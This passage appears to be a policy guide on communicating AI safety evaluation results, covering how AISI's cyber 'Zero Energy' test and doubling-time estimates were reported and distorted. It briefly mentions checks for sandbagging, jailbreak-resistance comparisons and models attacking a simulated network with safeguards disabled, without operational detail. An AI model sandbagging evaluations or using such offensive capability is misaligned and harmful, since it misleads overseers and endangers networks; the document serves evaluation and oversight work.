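- Keep some tasks private and give them to several generations of models. If public scores rise much faster than private ones, find out why before publishing the public trend.
- Compare results with an easier version of the same task. A model that solves the hard version but fails the easy one may have memorised the answer or cheated. If it fails an easy version that weaker models pass, look for a technical fault first, then for sandbagging.
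- Publish how many runs were excluded for each model, and why. Give the score with those runs left out and with them counted as failures, so that readers can see whether the trend depends on the choice.

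## Presenting results to ministers and the public

The people who act on a test result rarely read the technical report. A minister may get one page and the public only a headline. By then, someone has decided whether to name the model, which number to put first and which test conditions to leave out.

### Four ways to publish a result

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from two years of testing without naming the models. Anonymity probably makes developers more willing to share models early, because they don't risk coming last in a government ranking. Attackers also can't use the report to find out which model would help them most.

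The drawback of not naming systems is that nobody can hold a particular developer to account. When AISI reported that one system had taken 40 times as long to jailbreak as another, customers of the weaker system couldn't find out that it was the one they were using, and its developer came under no public pressure to improve it.

AISI named models in its 2026 posts. Its post on Zero Energy names the two successful models in the title and explains in the introduction that testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Naming models lets outsiders compare AISI's findings with other tests of the same models and with the developers' claims.

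But a named result can look like a ranking when it isn't one. The Zero Energy post covered only three models, all from OpenAI, and AISI said it expected to test other companies' models in future. A reader could still easily have concluded that OpenAI's models were the most dangerous. Naming might also make developers less willing to cooperate, although there is no public evidence that it has.

CAISI names models and compares them by country. This suits officials who must decide whether an agency can use a Chinese model. CAISI can also publish a poor result for an open-weight model without risking its access to the next one. But its recent public evaluations mostly use American models as the baseline, so readers learn much more about how far Chinese models trail than about the risks of the leading American ones. CAISI's duty to represent American interests also gives critics a reason to suspect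 its choice of tests, so it needs to publish every score.

Private briefings can include details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how a model carried out an attack. According to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI uses its findings in its daily contact with companies, national security bodies and other governments. AISI also has a direct link to the prime minister. The government's press release of the same day, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, identifies Jade Leung as both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. However, outsiders can't judge whether a private briefing was balanced or whether ministers acted on it.

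A government can publish a briefing after ministers have received it. On 29 November 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the pace of AI development. His office published the letter the next day.

Naming models after a delay could preserve some of the benefits of anonymity. If AISI named the models in its pooled results a year later, outsiders could check the trend model by model, and developers would have had time to fix weaknesses. This would work less well for open-weight models, because a weakness in a downloaded copy may never be fixed.

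### How "upper bound" disappeared

AISI's estimate that cyber task lengths were doubling every eight months came with an important qualification. Here is how the government presented it on 18 December 2025:

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trends Report, beside the chart | "roughly eight months, as an estimated upper bound" |
| Trends Report, executive summary, on cyber tasks | "doubling roughly every eight months" |
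| Trends Report, opening of the executive summary | "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months" |
| Press release | "roughly doubling every eight months", for "some cyber tasks" |
| Factsheet | No doubling time |

An upper bound on the doubling time gives a minimum speed of progress, because a shorter doubling time means faster growth. Task length grows eightfold in two years if it doubles every eight months, and 16-fold if it doubles every six. The phrase "upper bound" is easy to misread as a limit on how fast models can improve.

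Officials who read only the executive summary would probably have taken eight months as AISI's best estimate, with slower growth as likely as faster growth. They would have been less prepared for AISI's next estimate, which was 4.7 months. Adding "or faster" after "every eight months" would have preserved the meaning.

The summary's opening also replaced task length with "performance", which is a different measure. Task length can keep doubling, but a success rate of 50% can double only once, to 100%.

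The AI Security Institute gave the task length as "less than ten minutes" for early 2023 and "over an hour" for mid-2025. The words "less than" and "over" matter, because treating the figures as exactly ten minutes and one hour gives about 2.6 doublings in roughly 28 months, or one every 11 months. An 11-month doubling time is well above the upper bound.

The press release introduced other changes. The report described expert-level tasks as typically requiring more than ten years of experience, but the press release described them as requiring "up to 10 years", which could include tasks that require only one year. The press release also credited AI with helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "previously" out of their reach, although the report gave no comparison group that could show this.

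The government did keep the broader warnings. It stated that the results came from controlled tests and were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks today. A general warning can go into a press release as a separate paragraph, but a qualification attached to one number is easier to lose because people copy the number without it. Reporters who relied on the press release could not have known that eight months was an upper bound.

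### From 12 runs to "five hours"

AISI put the main condition of the Zero Energy test near the top of its post, but much of the coverage began with the fastest run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) used that time in its headline, as did Constantin's article. The median run took almost three times as long. The fastest time also depends on the number of runs, since more runs give more chances of an unusually quick one. Constantin gave the median in the article and mentioned the disabled safeguards directly below the headline.

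Part of the problem began at AISI, when de Zoete wrote on X that the models "blew through" the tests. He did not mention the safeguards, the lack of defenders or the setup error. His phrase then appeared in one version of the title of Constantin's article. A short post from the head of an institute can reach more people than the institute's technical report, so it needs to mention at least one of the main conditions.

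EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) described 12 runs on one network as 12 tests, which makes it sound as if the model had broken into 12 different networks. Semafor also overstated the scope of AISI's July study, which covered only computer security. The headline of its article announced that open-weight models were catching up to the frontier, and Semafor mentioned the limit to cyber capabilities only in the text.

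A short report can still include the test conditions. Thesis9 described the disabled safeguards, the lack of a security team and the setup error in its opening paragraph. It then said plainly that the result did not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

In its November letter, AISI wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but that it was "highly uncertain" about this. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the prime minister's appearance before MPs on 30 November, when he read the passage aloud, including the caveat. Burnham also read AISI's statement that nobody knew whether AI could build better AI without people, but added that this prospect seemed to have come "a lot closer" in recent months.

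The headline of the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) demanded that humans stay in control of AI. The Straits Times followed with *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That headline kept the word "could" but left out "highly uncertain", and it presented AISI's tentative judgement as the prime minister's warning.

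### Putting a size on uncertainty

If AISI calls a forecast "highly uncertain", a minister learns that AISI might be wrong, but not how likely AISI thinks the outcome is. The phrase could describe a 10% chance or a 60% chance, and the minister might make a different decision in each case.

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale to avoid this problem. A "realistic possibility" means a chance of about 40% to 50%, "likely" means 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. The National Cyber Security Centre uses the scale in all its assessments and predictions. In its assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027, it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences did not improve, which readers with the scale can interpret as slightly less than an even chance.

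The scale helps only if writers use its terms. In its blog post on Zero Energy, the NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks. "Possible" isn't one of the scale's terms, and "a proportion" could mean 1% or 50%. The warning is fair, but a department couldn't use it to estimate how many of its networks were at risk.

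Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look less credible. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of figures. The participants were members of the public reading about subjects such as unemployment, so the results may not apply fully to ministers reading about AI. The results still suggest that AISI would have lost little trust by writing "eight months or less" in its summary.

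The full report needs more detail than a briefing. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and includes examples of good reporting and a three-page template. Under the standard, developers would explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. *STREAM* is expert advice on what to disclose, so it doesn't establish that readers of fuller reports make better decisions.

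AISI's Trends Report meets some of these aims. For example, it gives the expert baselines and the usual number of attempts per task. But it doesn't identify the models, and it gives the odds ratio from its plan-writing study without the underlying success rates. A checklist makes such gaps easier to spot. In the US, NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people. The guidance could make reports of those studies more consistent.

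### What the cyber centre told organisations to do

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the results. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warns all organisations that progress in frontier models has changed the risks they face. AISI's earlier *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced joint recommendations with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, detect intrusions and respond to them.

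The December advice was more urgent. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC asked organisations to take these steps:

- Disconnect from the internet anything that doesn't need to be on it.
- Install security updates on the remaining internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and monitor them continuously.
- Replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and assume until then that attackers may already be inside.
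- Use stronger login methods, keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack.

The NCSC acknowledged that none of this was new, but said the risk of delay had changed. It warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, so organisations might need to reconsider risks they had previously accepted.

It also said that the result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and that defenders could probably detect such attacks. The NCSC expected open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months.

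The test supports the advice only indirectly. The NCSC's first priority was to protect systems that face the internet, but because of the setup error, Zero Energy barely tested breaking in from outside. Still, keeping a model out matters more if it can take over a network once it is inside. The network also lacked recent security updates, so the test couldn't show how much it would have helped to install updates sooner.

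The advice is still sound because closing unnecessary connections also protects against human attackers, and so would be worthwhile even if AISI had overestimated the models. A costlier measure that defended only against AI would have needed stronger evidence. There was also evidence from outside the laboratory. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection or more reporting may explain some of that increase, but the increase fits the direction of AISI's results.

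### Using results to buy AI

In the US, evaluations may also influence what the government buys. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Under the agreement, CAISI will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a service through which federal agencies can use AI models.

Agencies choosing a model to buy need different information than officials tracking the frontier do. CAISI's combined score can help an agency rule out models that are clearly too weak, but it can't show which of several models with similar scores is better, and it doesn't measure how well a model handles the agency's own documents. The agency would also need to test the models on typical work, check how well they resist planted instructions, and compare their cost per completed task.

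The agency must also buy the same version CAISI tested, with the same safeguards. If the supplier later changes the model, the agency will need to repeat at least the most important tests. The agreement therefore gives CAISI a reason to run shorter tests more often, alongside its detailed evaluations of new releases.

A misleading comparison also does more harm when it informs procurement, because an agency could sign a contract based on it. If CAISI's results are to influence purchases, suppliers should be able to see the scoring rules and challenge errors, even when the questions must stay private.

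### The Commons case for legal access

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the government's lack of legal power to obtain models for testing. The committee praises AISI's work but notes that it depends on voluntary cooperation from developers, who can refuse access before release, leave incidents unreported or disregard AISI's assessment when it differs from their own.

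Access would solve only the first of those problems, so the committee also called for independent checks of developers' safety claims, mandatory reporting of incidents and a power to restrict or stop a model's release. It argued that the government, which is answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. Under this arrangement, AISI would supply evidence and ministers would have to defend how they used it.

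In 2024, an earlier Commons committee was concerned about reports that AISI couldn't get access to some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. Its chair, Greg Clark, called on the next government to name developers who didn't submit their models, Professional Security reported. Naming them would require no new law, but it would work only on companies that cared about bad publicity.

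A legal right to access also has limits. The committee noted that most of the leading models come from companies in the US and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a company might then delay its British launch. A British law also wouldn't settle what an American company should do when the White House asks it to hold a model back, as happened in September. Developers might also start to provide only what the law required. AISI now gets some things that would be hard to specify in a statute, such as early checkpoints with the safeguards switched off. A legal right would therefore be most useful against a company that refused to cooperate, and it would work best alongside the existing partnerships.

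On 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the committee that the government was considering the "full range of potential interventions". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) accepted that the government couldn't rely solely on developers to assess their own risks. He announced stronger cyber defences for government, a team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and a review of how a planned cyber security law could better protect essential services. None of these measures would give AISI a right to test models.

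Burnham came closer to the committee's position on 30 November. He set out four principles: human control of AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. The independent experts doing the verification might work inside AI companies. Byrne, who chairs the committee, said the principles were similar to many of those in its report. But Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation before Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and did not commit to a law.

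The government's formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* should come early in 2027, as the two-month period for responding to a committee report ends around 18 January. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, states the same two-month limit for its own recommendations.

Parliament also expects AISI to account for its work. In September, the Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had offered a hearing date during a parliamentary recess. AISI appeared alongside senior officials on 13 October, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). At the same session, MPs heard from current and former employees of AI companies, so they could compare the developers' accounts with AISI's.

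### A briefing note on Zero Energy

A useful note gives the finding, the conditions, the uncertainty, the limits, the change since the last test and the decision it affects. For Zero Energy, a minister's note could read:

> OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 runs, without human help. A typical run took 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the model reach internal systems from the start, so the test does not show that the public version can break into a real company from the internet or avoid detection. Twelve successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network, and the rate on other networks is unknown. In April, the best model completed an easier network in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed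 every attempt at the hardest one. Open-weight models will probably reach Astra's level in 2027, so ministers need to decide whether every department should have to update internet-facing systems within hours.

The note leaves out the names of AISI's partners, the five months construction took and the fastest run, because none of them would change the decision. It includes the setup error because the error changed what the test measured.

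If the decision were about OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber capability, the note should explain that the models received only a goal and that AISI had planted no route. It should also mention OpenAI's alternative criterion for that level, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A test on one simulated network can't show that a model meets that criterion. The note should keep to OpenAI's wording of the rating. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the company said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, which is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached it.

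The version below would mislead a minister, although most of its numbers are correct:

> AI can now break into any secure company in five hours for $50 (a). OpenAI's newest model passed all 12 of the government's hardest cyber tests (b), proving that it succeeds 100% of the time (c). In July, AI couldn't do this at all, so its hacking ability has exploded in a few months (d). Anyone with an OpenAI account now has this power (e). The experts spent five months building a network that AI destroyed in an afternoon (f).

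| Error | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| (a) | AISI tested one simulated network, and the time and cost come from the fastest run. |
| (b) | The model made 12 runs on the same network. EconoTimes made this mistake. |
| (c) | A perfect record in 12 runs doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. |
| (d) | One OpenAI model failed every attempt and later ones always succeeded. Scores of 0% and 100% can't show how fast ability grew. |
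| (e) | AISI switched off safeguards that apply to public users. |
| (f) | Building a test and passing it are different jobs. The model also took control of the network and didn't destroy it. |

Correcting these six statements wouldn't be enough, because the note also omits that the evaluation had no defenders and gave the models a head start. An editor who checked only the claims on the page would miss both omissions. The safest check is to compare the finished note with the technical report's list of conditions and ask whether any missing condition could change the reader's decision.
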